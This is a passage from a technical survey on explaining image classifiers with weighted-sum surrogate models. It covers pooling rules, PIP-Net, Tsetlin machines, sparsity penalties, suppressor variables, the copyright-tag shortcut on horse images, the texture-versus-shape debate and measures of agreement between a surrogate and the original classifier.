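The test is lenient, because only one of the 49 positions in a 7×7 grid has to predict the right class. On ordinary ImageNet, the local figure is no better than top-5 accuracy, which allows five predictions for the whole image. On ImageNet-A it is clearly better, so averaging probably does hide useful evidence there. Maximum pooling would not necessarily have corrected those errors, because some positions favor wrong classes, and the most confident position might be one of them. Karjauv also warns against treating the pooling rules as interchangeable, because the rule affects what a network learns during training.

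A network trained with average pooling can still learn local detectors. Karjauv made synthetic images with three to five geometric symbols each and labeled each image with one of its symbols, chosen at random. The chosen symbol could not be predicted from the image, so whole-image accuracy stayed near 26%, the rate expected from chance. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on these images correctly identified a symbol at 94% of the positions that contained one. A small vision transformer reached 63%, with a training recipe that Karjauv had not tuned for it.

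### PIP-Net

*PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023) built a classifier around maximum pooling and non-negative weights. The classifier is a model of this form but not a surrogate, since it learned from true labels.

At each position in the image, PIP-Net computes one number per prototype, which is a patch pattern such as a wing or an ear. A softmax makes these numbers sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. The network keeps each prototype's highest value anywhere in the image. To score a class, it multiplies these values by that class's weights, which are zero or more, and adds the results. The weights cannot be negative because prototypes "can only add evidence for a class", according to *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper on chest X-rays that also describes PIP-Net. There is no bias term, so an image that matches no prototype scores near zero for every class. With a threshold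 that accepted 95% of pet photographs, a PIP-Net trained on pets also accepted 12.9% of bird photographs but only 0.9% of car photographs.

Nauta and colleagues wanted each prototype to represent a single concept that a person would recognize. In their example, children in a cartoon are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog. A network trained only on the labels "happy" and "sad" could use one prototype for both the sun and the dog, because both lead to the label "happy". Nauta and colleagues therefore first train PIP-Net without labels. They make two altered versions of each image and train the network to assign the same patch to the same prototype in both. A second training term requires every prototype to appear somewhere in each batch of images, which prevents the network from assigning every patch to the same prototype.

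PIP-Net then trains on the labels, using a method that removes unneeded weights. Suppose three classes score 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1, and the second is correct. An ordinary softmax gives the second class a probability of 0.98, so reducing the other two scores would barely lower the loss. During training, PIP-Net replaces each score s with log(s² + 1), which lowers the probability to 0.85. Shrinking the weights for the wrong classes can then lower the loss appreciably. More than 99% of the weights end up at zero. At test time, the network skips the logarithm and uses the plain sum as the score.

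With ConvNeXt as its base network, PIP-Net reached 84.3% accuracy on 200 bird species using 495 prototypes, about four of which contributed to the predicted class in a typical image. On average, 93% of a bird prototype's ten best-matching patches showed the same body part, compared with 46% for ProtoPNet. On 158 ImageNet classes, PIP-Net reached 85%, while an ordinary ConvNeXt reached 91%. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that PIP-Net does not count how many times a prototype occurs, so it may fail when two classes differ only in that number.

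### The convolutional Tsetlin machine

*The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues, 2019) replaces numerical detectors with logical rules. The model, which also learns from labels, first reduces the image to bits, for example black and white pixels. Each detector, called a clause, is a list of conditions joined by "and", such as "this pixel is on, that one is off", and can leave most pixels in the patch unconstrained. The clause is true for the image if at least one patch satisfies it, so the pooling is a logical "or". For each class, the model adds the weights of the true clauses that support the class and subtracts the weights of those that oppose it.

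Every possible condition in every clause has a small counter, called a Tsetlin automaton, and the clause includes the condition when the counter is above its midpoint. Training examples move the counters up or down one step at a time, without using gradients. If several patches satisfy a clause, the algorithm picks one of them at random to learn from.

The "and" inside a clause lets it detect combinations of pixels, as a toy dataset shows. The images are 4×4 random bits, except for the upper right 2×2 corner, where a diagonal line means class 1 and a horizontal or vertical line means class 0. Each corner pixel is on half the time in both classes, so no single pixel carries any information about the class. A weighted sum of pixels therefore can't separate the classes, but a clause over the whole corner can. Even with 40% of the training labels flipped, the model averaged 99.99% accuracy, compared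 with 91% for a simple convolutional network.

The clauses can also include conditions on the patch's coordinates, such as "in the left third of the image". The model can therefore use a pattern's absolute position, which plain pooling discards. It still can't require one clause to match to the left of another.

Each clause is readable, but a good model needs many of them. On handwritten digits, 250 clauses per class gave 98.8% accuracy and 8,000 gave 99.3%. On small pictures of clothing, the same increase raised accuracy from 88.3% to 91.2%. With ten classes, the larger models have 80,000 clauses, too many for a person to read in practice.

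Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, moved to colour photographs of faces and shared one pool of clauses among all the labels, giving each clause a separate signed weight for each label. On seven facial attributes, their model with 25,000 clauses scored 86.6% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 88.1% for ResNet-50. To explain a prediction, they draw each matching clause onto the image where it matched, scale it by its weight, and add the drawings together. The combined picture is easier to read than thousands of clauses, but like a heat map, it doesn't show which clauses produced it.

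### Fitting the weights to the original classifier

A surrogate needs the same ingredients as these models but learns from another model's predictions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives the general objective as minimising L(g, h) + λR(g), where h is the original classifier, g is the surrogate, L measures their disagreement, R measures the surrogate's complexity, and λ sets how heavily complexity is penalised.

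The builder starts by collecting the original classifier's outputs on a large set of images. The set should include hard negatives, such as ambulances for a school-bus surrogate, because almost any bus-like pattern can distinguish school buses from easy negatives.

The builder next chooses a target for the surrogate to fit. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, distinguishes hard labels, which keep only the classifier's decision, from soft targets, which keep its probability. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same hard label. The raw class score preserves still more detail, since for a yes-or-no classifier, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 correspond to scores 4.6 points apart. Scores therefore give the surrogate more information per image, but fitting them also means matching differences in confidence that never affect a decision. In a classifier with many classes,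 the score for one class doesn't determine the decision, because a rival class may score higher. A builder who wants to explain decisions can use the yes-or-no answer, or the gap between the class's score and its strongest rival's. Some commercial services return only the answer, so it is the only target available.

The classifier's decisions need balancing. If it accepts one image in a thousand, a surrogate that always rejects will agree with it 99.9% of the time. The usual remedy is to give accepted and rejected images equal total weight. If P of the M images are accepted, each accepted image gets weight M/(2P) and each rejected image gets weight M/(2(M − P)). Tredowicz and colleagues train on batches of four accepted and eight rejected images, for which the formula gives weights of 1.5 and 0.75.

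Write pₖ(n) for the pooled response of detector k on image n, tₙ for the target (0, 1 or a probability) and cₙ for the balancing weight. The surrogate's score and probability are

sₙ = b + Σₖ wₖ pₖ(n)  and  qₙ = 1 / (1 + e^(−sₙ))

and the fit chooses b and the weights wₖ to minimise

(1/M) Σₙ cₙ [ −tₙ log qₙ − (1 − tₙ) log(1 − qₙ) ] + λ Σₖ |wₖ|

The bracket is the log loss, which is small when the surrogate gives a high probability to the classifier's answer. For raw scores zₙ, the squared error (sₙ − zₙ)² replaces the log loss. If the detectors and the pooling rule are fixed, the problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

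The penalty on |wₖ| makes some weights exactly zero because it pulls a weight toward zero equally hard however small the weight is. A detector's weight therefore stays at zero unless using the detector reduces the disagreement by more than λ per unit of weight. A penalty on wₖ² pulls less as the weight shrinks, so it leaves many small weights in place.

The builder should rescale the pooled responses to a common spread before applying either penalty. Detector A from the earlier example needs a weight of 98 to contribute one point under mean pooling, but a weight of 1 under maximum pooling. Without rescaling, the penalty would tend to remove small, rare patterns because their averages are low.

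The remaining choices, above all λ and the score needed for acceptance, should be made using a second set of images that was not used in the fit. The acceptance threshold has to be set this way because balancing greatly inflates the surrogate's estimate of how common acceptance is. A third set then gives an unbiased measure of agreement on images of that kind. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes stricter methods that require g(x) = h(x) for every possible input, but a short sum of patterns will rarely satisfy that condition for a deep network.

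### What sparsity buys and costs

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, measured the effect of sparsity on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They kept its 2,048 final features and fitted a new last layer to predict the labels, so the result is a modified classifier and not a surrogate. Their penalty, called the elastic net, mixes the two kinds:

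λ [ α Σₖ |wₖ| + (1 − α)/2 · Σₖ wₖ² ]

They fitted the layer for a series of λ values, from one so large that every weight was zero down to one that left the layer dense. They then picked the sparsest version whose accuracy on held-out images was within 5% of the best.

The new sparse layer used about 20 features per class, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. Wong and colleagues also tried keeping the original dense layer and looking only at its largest weights. The dense layer's accuracy was 58.5% with only the ten largest weights per class and 55.2% without them, so a list of its top ten features would have left out much of what it relied on. The sparse layer's accuracy was 69.8% with only its top ten and 10.8% without them.

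In another test, people saw five features that a layer used for an unnamed class and picked which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They chose correctly 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing. Each group was predicting the model whose features it saw, so the 63% is evidence that people can follow the sparse model, but not that they understood the original network.

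Sparsity has a less obvious drawback when detectors overlap. In the toy school-bus example, the window and yellow-panel detectors responded identically, and the original classifier gave windows a weight of 10. A penalty on absolute weights is the same for 10 on windows, 10 on panels or any split between them, so chance differences in the data decide which pattern appears in the explanation. A penalty on squared weights is smallest with 5 on each. Neither penalty shows that the original classifier used only windows. A short list of patterns can therefore look more definite than the evidence behind it. A builder can check for this by refitting on different samples of images and seeing whether the list changes.

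### What sign constraints buy and cost

If no weight is negative, adding more of a pattern can never lower the score, and a rejection means that the image contained too little evidence for the class. Large contributions also can't cancel each other out. With mixed signs, a score of 1 might be 100 points for the class minus 99 against, which is hard to interpret.

Without negative weights, a surrogate has more trouble rejecting look-alikes. Suppose an ambulance has the same wheel and window responses as the toy bus, so its score is also 1, but the original classifier rejects it because of a red cross. If a cross detector has a mean response of 0.1, a weight of −20 brings the score down to −1 and the surrogate rejects the ambulance too. A surrogate without negative weights can't use the cross, so it needs some pattern that buses have and ambulances lack. PIP-Net has less of this problem because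 it scores all its classes together, so it can reject an ambulance as a bus if the ambulance class scores higher. A surrogate for a single class has no other class score to compare against. When Tredowicz and colleagues let a beagle scorecard subtract points, the share of similar-looking non-beagles that it correctly rejected rose from 16% to 31%.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

Pooling discards where patterns occur relative to one another, so the surrogate can't require windows to be above wheels. A detector can capture such an arrangement only if the whole arrangement fits inside its receptive field.

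The sum also limits how patterns can depend on each other. It can represent a simple "and" between two yes-or-no patterns, by giving each a weight of 1 and accepting above 1.5. It fails when there are two separate combinations. Suppose a classifier accepts a school bus if it finds wheels with windows, or a roof sign with yellow panels. It rejects wheels with a roof sign, which could be a taxi, and windows with yellow panels, which could be a house. Let the weights be a for wheels, c for windows, s for the sign and p for the panels, and let T be the total needed. The surrogate would have to satisfy

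a + c > T and s + p > T, but a + s ≤ T and c + p ≤ T

Adding the two conditions on the left gives a + c + s + p > 2T, and adding the two on the right gives a + c + s + p ≤ 2T, so no weights can meet all four conditions.

Networks may well combine cues in this way. Karjauv trained a ResNet-18 with a three-layer network after pooling instead of the usual single linear layer. Whole-image accuracy rose slightly, from 70.5% to 71.4%, but the share of object positions that gave the right class on their own fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. Karjauv tentatively suggests that the extra layers use combinations of features that come together only after pooling. A small vision transformer showed almost no such drop, perhaps because attention had already mixed information across its positions.

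One fix is to add a separately weighted term for each pair of patterns. Fifty detectors have 1,225 pairs, so the explanation becomes too long to read unless the sparsity penalty removes nearly all of these terms.

### Logical formulas instead of sums

Rule explanations show directly which patterns go together. *POEM* (Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava, 2023) produces rules such as "if sofa then living room". It divides each image into named objects, materials and colours, and tags the image with a concept only if that concept overlaps a region that mattered to the network's prediction. It keeps the ten concepts most informative about the network's predictions and looks for patterns with three rule-finding methods, including a decision tree. Like a surrogate, the rules describe the network's predictions, not the true labels. Users can also retrieve the exceptions, such as images with a sofa that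 the network did not classify as living rooms.

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, use formulas of the kind that the weighted sum could not capture. A monotone formula in disjunctive normal form is a list of alternatives joined by "or". Each alternative is a set of concepts joined by "and", and no concept appears with "not". To find the alternatives for one image, they blur everything, then uncover the labelled objects one at a time. A set of objects is sufficient if uncovering it restores at least 95% of the class's original score, and minimal if no smaller set within it does. Trying every set would take too long, so they continue with only the three most promising sets at each step. Across many images, they then repeatedly choose the set that explains the most images not yet covered.

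For a classifier of rooms and other scenes, the formula for "bedroom" begins "bed, or wall and bed, or wall and background". Vasu and colleagues explain that each alternative comes with a share of images. A bed alone was enough in 26% of bedroom images, and in another 25% the network needed the wall as well. The formula therefore lists "wall and bed" separately, even though in logic any image with both already satisfies "bed".

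About 20 alternatives covered roughly 85% of new images for the two classes that Vasu and colleagues plot. Covering an image is easier than predicting its class, since a wall and a floor may be sufficient for several kinds of room. When they arranged the rules for all classes into one ordered list, it matched the classifiers' answers on 74–76% of scene images, but on only 50–53% of images in a second dataset where the concepts were parts of objects. The 76% is the better measure of how much of the classifier's behaviour the list explains, because the list is supposed to reproduce the classifier's mistakes too. Vasu and colleagues instead divide it by the classifier's accuracy of about 90% and conclude that the list explains about 85%.

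The method assumes that uncovering more of an image never lowers the score, which is not always true. For the vision transformer on scenes, images reduced to one sufficient set scored slightly higher on average than the full images. The formulas also require labelled objects and, like the sums, ignore spatial arrangement.

Formulas describe gradual accumulation poorly. A sum can express "any three of these ten patterns" by giving each a weight of 1 and accepting totals above 2.5, but a formula needs 120 alternatives. A classifier that adds up many weak clues will therefore have a short sum but an unreadable formula. If a few separate combinations of patterns are each enough for the classifier to accept an image, a short formula may describe it even though no sum does so accurately. A builder who doesn't know which kind of classifier they have can fit both a sum and a formula and compare them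 on the same held-out images.

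## Reading which features drive a decision

To explain a decision with a fitted surrogate, a reader ranks the detectors by contribution, looks at the patches they respond to, names each pattern, and checks whether the names fit on new images. Each step can go wrong even when the surrogate closely matches the original classifier's scores.

### From contributions to names

For a single image, the general form lets us rank features by how much each contributes to the score. In the toy bus example, windows contributed 3 points and wheels 1, so windows rank first. Ranking by weight alone would be a mistake, because a detector with a large weight may hardly respond to that image.

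For a whole class, ranking detectors by average contribution favours patterns that are present everywhere. Suppose the school-bus surrogate also had a tarmac detector with weight 4 and a mean response of 0.5 in every image. Tarmac would contribute 2 points, more than the wheels, but it would never affect which images the surrogate accepts. A better measure is the detector's weight times the difference between its average response in accepted images and in rejected ones. For tarmac this is zero. If wheels average 0.2 in accepted images and 0.05 in rejected ones, it is 5 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 0.75. The values for all detectors add up to the difference in average score between the two groups. The ranking depends on which rejected images the reader chooses, since wheels separate buses from flowers but not from ambulances.

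Next, the reader looks at patches from the whole range of responses. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, divided each unit's range, from zero to its maximum, into eight equal bands and plotted which image classes fell into each. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features became much easier to interpret when the display of examples showed the most responsive patch and class as well as the most responsive image.

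A feature's name is only a guess until it predicts how the feature responds to new images. Oikarinen and Weng automated this check with SigLIP, a separate model that estimates how likely an image is to contain what a description names. They predicted each feature's responses to new images from its description and SigLIP's estimates. For the last layer of features in a ResNet-50, predictions based on three earlier naming methods had average correlations of 0.09 to 0.19 with the real responses. Predictions based on Oikarinen and Weng's own descriptions, which are weighted lists of up to ten concepts, reached 0.38.

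In a stricter test, Oikarinen and Weng replaced a unit's real responses with the predicted ones and measured the change in the network's loss. A perfect description would score 1, and always predicting the unit's average response would score 0. Their descriptions averaged 0.07 and the earlier ones at most 0.02. SigLIP's errors may account for part of the shortfall, but they think much of it arises because single units have no simple explanation.

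### What the strongest responses leave out

People often name a detector by looking at only the ten or so images it responds to most strongly. To find out how much this misses, Oikarinen and Weng switched off each unit of the ResNet-50 in turn and recorded how accuracy and loss changed on each ImageNet validation image. For each unit, they sorted the images by its response and added up the sizes of the changes.

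| Images with the strongest responses | Average share of a unit's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03% of images) | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

The top 15 images have about nine times as much effect as 15 average ones, but they are too few to account for much of the total. The measure counts many tiny changes on unremarkable images as heavily as a few decisive ones, and it covers all 1,000 classes. The strongest responses may therefore matter more for a particular class than they appear to in the table.

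A unit's weaker responses can be to something different from what activates it most. Unit 136 in the network's last stage responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. Someone who saw only the images that activate it most would call it a snow detector and misread its contribution to a dog's score.

In a surrogate, the importance of weak responses depends on the pooling rule. Suppose a detector responds with 1 at two of 196 positions and with 0.05 at the other 194. The responses add up to 11.7, and the two strong ones supply only 2 of that. With mean pooling, 83% of the detector's contribution comes from the weak positions, which a display of top patches would never show. With maximum pooling, only the strongest position in each image counts, though in many images that response may also be weak. The builder can calculate these shares exactly before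 naming any detectors.

### When equally good fits disagree

The toy bus's window and yellow-panel detectors are identical, so they can share the weight in any proportion. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) makes the same point about additive models in general. The table shows how the split changes the contributions. Both patterns have a mean response of 0.3, and all four pairs of weights give the toy bus the same score.

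| Window weight | Panel weight | Window contribution | Panel contribution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 15 | −5 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3 |

In the last row, yellow panels look like evidence against a school bus, but a penalty on the size of the weights would rule that row out.

When detectors' responses rise and fall together, only their total contribution is certain, so the reader should report that total for the group, such as "3 points for windows or yellow panels".

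### Patterns that only cancel noise

A detector can also have a large weight without being related to the class. Suppose the wheel detector responds to both wheels and glare, with response s + d, where s is the amount of wheel and d the amount of glare. Another detector responds only to glare, with response d. The surrogate can recover s exactly by subtracting the second response from the first, which gives the wheel detector a weight of 1 and the glare detector a weight of −1.

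| Image | Wheel detector (s + d) | Glare detector (d) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels, no glare | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wheels, glare | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| No wheels, no glare | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No wheels, glare | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four kinds of image are equally common, glare gives no information about whether there are wheels. Yet its weight is as large as the wheel detector's, and in a glaring photograph its contribution of −1 looks like evidence against a bus. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) suggests lighting, weather and objects that block the view as possible suppressors in image classification. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes from such examples that linear models are harder to interpret than people assume, which directly challenges surrogates that add up weighted patterns.

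In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues proposed using the covariance between each feature and the model's output instead, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. In the table, the covariance with the score is 0.25 for the wheel detector and 0 for the glare detector. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same zero covariance for a suppressor in a two-feature classification problem. Pixel flipping and permutation importance, two common methods that disturb the inputs and measure the effect, still assigned importance to the suppressor in that problem.

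Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended the idea to classifiers that are not linear. Their method, PatternLocal, starts with a linear surrogate for one image, such as LIME's. It then takes real training images, gives more weight to those that resemble the image, and computes the surrogate's output ŷ for each. The importance of feature x is

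Cov(x, ŷ) / (Var(ŷ) + λ)

where λ is a small constant that keeps the result stable when few images are similar.

In one test, the three inputs were s₁ + d, s₂ − d and d, and the class depended only on whether s₁ and s₂ had the same sign. LIME and two other methods gave the third input substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none. However, the accompanying proof uses the covariances of the whole dataset. In a very narrow neighbourhood, the inputs vary almost independently and the corrected values become proportional to the original weights again, so the correction depends on the neighbourhood's width.

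The image tests used Tetris-like shapes hidden in noise, so the correct pixels were known. In some versions the noise was smoothed, which made background pixels useful for cancelling the noise on top of the shape. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other explanation methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes moved and rotated. But for moving shapes in smoothed noise, it did no better than simple edge filters, which ignore the classifier, and sometimes did worse. The filters had an advantage because the shapes have sharp outlines. They failed on two example brain scans whose artificial lesions lacked clear edges. On those scans, PatternLocal matched the lesions better than LIME did.

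Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings against the known correct pixels, which nobody has for ordinary photographs. They also warn that PatternLocal needs aligned images, such as medical scans. A pattern-detector surrogate does not need aligned images, because a wheel detector's pooled response means the same thing wherever the wheel is.

Crediting a suppressor may not be a mistake, because the surrogate in the table does use glare, and its score would change if only the glare detector's response changed. Covariance, by contrast, credits patterns that the model ignores. The window and panel detectors have identical responses, so they have the same covariance with the score even if the surrogate gives windows a weight of 10 and panels a weight of 0. The weight is therefore the better guide to what the surrogate uses, and the covariance to what tends to accompany a high score.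 A detector with a large weight and almost no covariance is probably a suppressor, and the explanation should describe it as a correction, not as evidence.

### The copyright tag on the horses

The best-known discovery from reading a classifier of this kind concerns PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep network with a Fisher-vector classifier, a later development of the bag-of-features models. The Fisher-vector classifier measures how each small patch differs from the entries in a dictionary of typical patches and averages the results over the image. It then takes square roots, rescales and applies fixed weights. Apart from the square roots and rescaling, it has the general form. Both models learned from true labels, and neither was a surrogate for the other.

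| Class | Fisher vectors, average precision | Deep network, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Mean of 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% |

The two models recognized horses almost equally well. Bach and colleagues drew heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique that passes the class score back through the calculation and divides it among the pixels. For a horse photograph, the deep network's map marked the horse, while the Fisher-vector map marked a photographer's copyright tag in the bottom left corner. The average map over many horse images also had a hot spot in that corner.

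The Fisher-vector classifier identified boats mostly by the water below them. It identified sheep by the texture of the wool and some of the surrounding grass, and a human face counted as evidence against sheep. The deep network's map followed the outline of the sheep, which may explain the network's much higher precision.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) reports that about a fifth of the horse images had the tag. Removing the tag stopped the Fisher-vector classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Ordinary accuracy tests had missed the problem because the test photographs had the same tags.

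They also clustered the heat maps for the horse class and found four groups. In one group the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it relied on the tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other. An average over the class would combine all four. Someone building a surrogate can take the same precaution by clustering images by their lists of contributions before averaging.

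Bach and colleagues concluded that the deep network based its decisions on the object and ignored the context, but this does not hold for all deep networks. Using clustering, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their own fine-tuned network recognised some aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the images square, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. They had missed this when inspecting the maps by hand.

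If someone fitted a Fisher-vector model to the deep network's outputs as a surrogate, the horse tag would still predict the answer "horse", because it appears on photographs that the network labels as horses. The surrogate's explanation might then include the tag, even though removing it left the deep network's decision virtually unchanged. A shortcut found in a surrogate therefore still needs to be tested on the original classifier.

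### Named features in vision transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* has the largest set of hand-named features. It trains sparse autoencoders on the layers of three vision transformers: one trained on labels, one (CLIP) on images with captions, and one (DINOv2) on images alone. The researchers named 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in all, and cross-checked one another's descriptions.

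Early layers mostly contain simple features such as colours and lines, and later layers contain more object parts and whole objects. One feature in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the corner falls inside a single patch of the transformer's grid. A feature five layers later responds to the foreheads of many different animals. Each curve detector in an early layer responds most strongly to one angle, and together the detectors cover all angles.

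In a blind comparison, the researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated autoencoder features as more interpretable than the network's raw units in every layer. The middle layers scored lower than the early and late ones. Some middle-layer features stood for things that are hard to describe, such as the narrow space between two objects.

These ratings measure whether people felt they could interpret a feature, not whether the name predicts its responses. The displays also mostly showed the strongest responses, so they may have left out a second meaning for some features, like the one the snow-and-dog unit had.

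Other features respond to certain rows, columns or single positions of the image, whatever is shown there. Pooling discards position, but a detector built from one of these features could reintroduce it. A surrogate that uses transformer features might therefore depend on where an object is, even though its formula has no term for location.

### Texture or shape?

Researchers have long disputed which visual cues networks use, and the answer bears on whether small patterns are enough to explain them. Brendel and Bethge's scrambled-image test had suggested that VGG-16 needs little information about overall shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the texture of another, to make pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People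 and four convolutional networks then classified the pictures into 16 categories.

Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16 and 42.9% for AlexNet. For several years, many researchers took this as evidence that convolutional networks recognise texture while people recognise shape. But after a ResNet-50 was trained on Stylized-ImageNet, in which every photograph has the texture of a random painting, its answers matched the shape 81% of the time, so the reliance on texture was not built into the design.

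Later work found faults in the pictures and in the scoring. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the borrowed texture fills the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture signal in any network that adds up evidence over the image. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them toward shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did.

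Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the score is a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%. They built a new set of images that show either a shape or a texture, each clear enough for people to recognise, and measured how highly a network ranked the correct class among all 1,000. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older images. Among ResNet-50s trained in different ways, the more accurate ones tended to be better with both cues.

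Even a perfect conflict test would show only which of two cues a network follows when they conflict. To measure how much a network relies on each cue in ordinary photographs, Burgert and colleagues removed one at a time. They cut images into a 3×3 or 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt large or small shapes, smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges, or removed the colour. The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained, for 16 categories.

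| | Shuffled 3×3 | Shuffled 6×6 | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training reduces this reliance. The result depends on the kind of image. ResNet-50s they trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those they trained on satellite images relied more on texture.

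Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may destroy more information about the class than smoothing does. They measured this damage without using the tested networks. They described each image by its wavelet responses and computed J, the spread between classes divided by the spread within them. They defined damage as 1 − J(altered)/J(clean), so an alteration that halves J does 0.5 damage. To suppress texture they used Gaussian blur, and to suppress shape they used a distortion that bends the image as if it were printed on rubber. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

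The two studies altered images in different ways, which probably explains part of their disagreement. Burgert and colleagues found that Gaussian blur removes more texture than their edge-preserving filter, but also more shape. Bending an image leaves its parts connected, while shuffling cuts through them and adds false edges. Even at the sample settings that Jiang and colleagues tried before matching the damage, four of the five networks did worse under blur than under distortion, so equalising the damage was not the only reason for the reversal. Jiang and colleagues' measure of damage also covers only the class information that wavelets can detect, which may not be the information the networks use.

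The dispute over convolutional networks is therefore still open, although both studies found that removing colour did the least harm on ordinary photographs. Vision transformers seem to depend less on either cue. In Jiang and colleagues' sample settings, five transformers kept about 84% of their accuracy under both blur and distortion, while the convolutional networks kept 68% under blur and 72% under distortion. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that most of the recent transformers it tested can use shape to separate an object from its background, but this doesn't show that they use shape to choose a label.

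### What small patches can show

A surrogate limited to small patches can detect wool, lettering, a wheel spoke or a copyright tag, but it cannot represent the outline of a sheep. Geirhos and colleagues measured how much this limit reduces accuracy by training BagNets on the stylised photographs, whose local texture does not indicate the class. The table gives top-5 accuracy for networks trained and tested on the same kind of image.

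| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

When texture isn't useful, the gap between ResNet-50 and the 33-pixel BagNet grows from 6.5 to 30 percentage points. The BagNet's 48.9% accuracy is still far above the 0.5% expected from guessing, so 33-pixel patches contain many informative fragments of shape. The local features that a surrogate of this kind identifies can therefore be parts of shapes, such as a beak or the corner of a window, as well as textures such as fur.

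Burgert and colleagues' shuffling test doesn't show whether the shapes ResNet-50 needs would fit into 33-pixel patches. A 6×6 grid cuts a 224-pixel image into pieces about 37 pixels wide, and fewer than 3% of the possible 33-pixel windows avoid a cut. The shuffle would therefore damage most of the surrogate's evidence too, so ResNet-50 could fall to 27.6% even if it relied heavily on 33-pixel patterns.

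A small-patch surrogate also cannot show whether a network relies on texture or shape. It only sees small patches, so it will explain "sheep" by wool or fragments of outline regardless of what the original classifier uses. Images that keep the outline but replace the wool are more informative. If the original classifier still labels them "sheep" and the surrogate does not, the original must be using something that the surrogate's patches or its sum cannot capture.

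## Measuring agreement with the original classifier

The obvious way to judge a surrogate is to count how often it disagrees with the original classifier over many images. Several measures of fidelity are based on this count, and they can give very different results for the same surrogate.

### Four measures

Suppose the original classifier accepts P of M test images. The surrogate accepts A of those P images and rejects R of the other M − P. Then

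share of equal decisions = (A + R) / M

balanced agreement = ½ [ A/P + R/(M − P) ]

The share of equal decisions is the chance that the two models agree on an image drawn at random from the test set. It is suitable when the test set resembles the images the classifier will receive in use and all disagreements matter equally. Balanced agreement gives equal total weight to the images the original classifier accepts and those it rejects, however rare acceptance is, so a surrogate that gives every image the same answer scores 50%.

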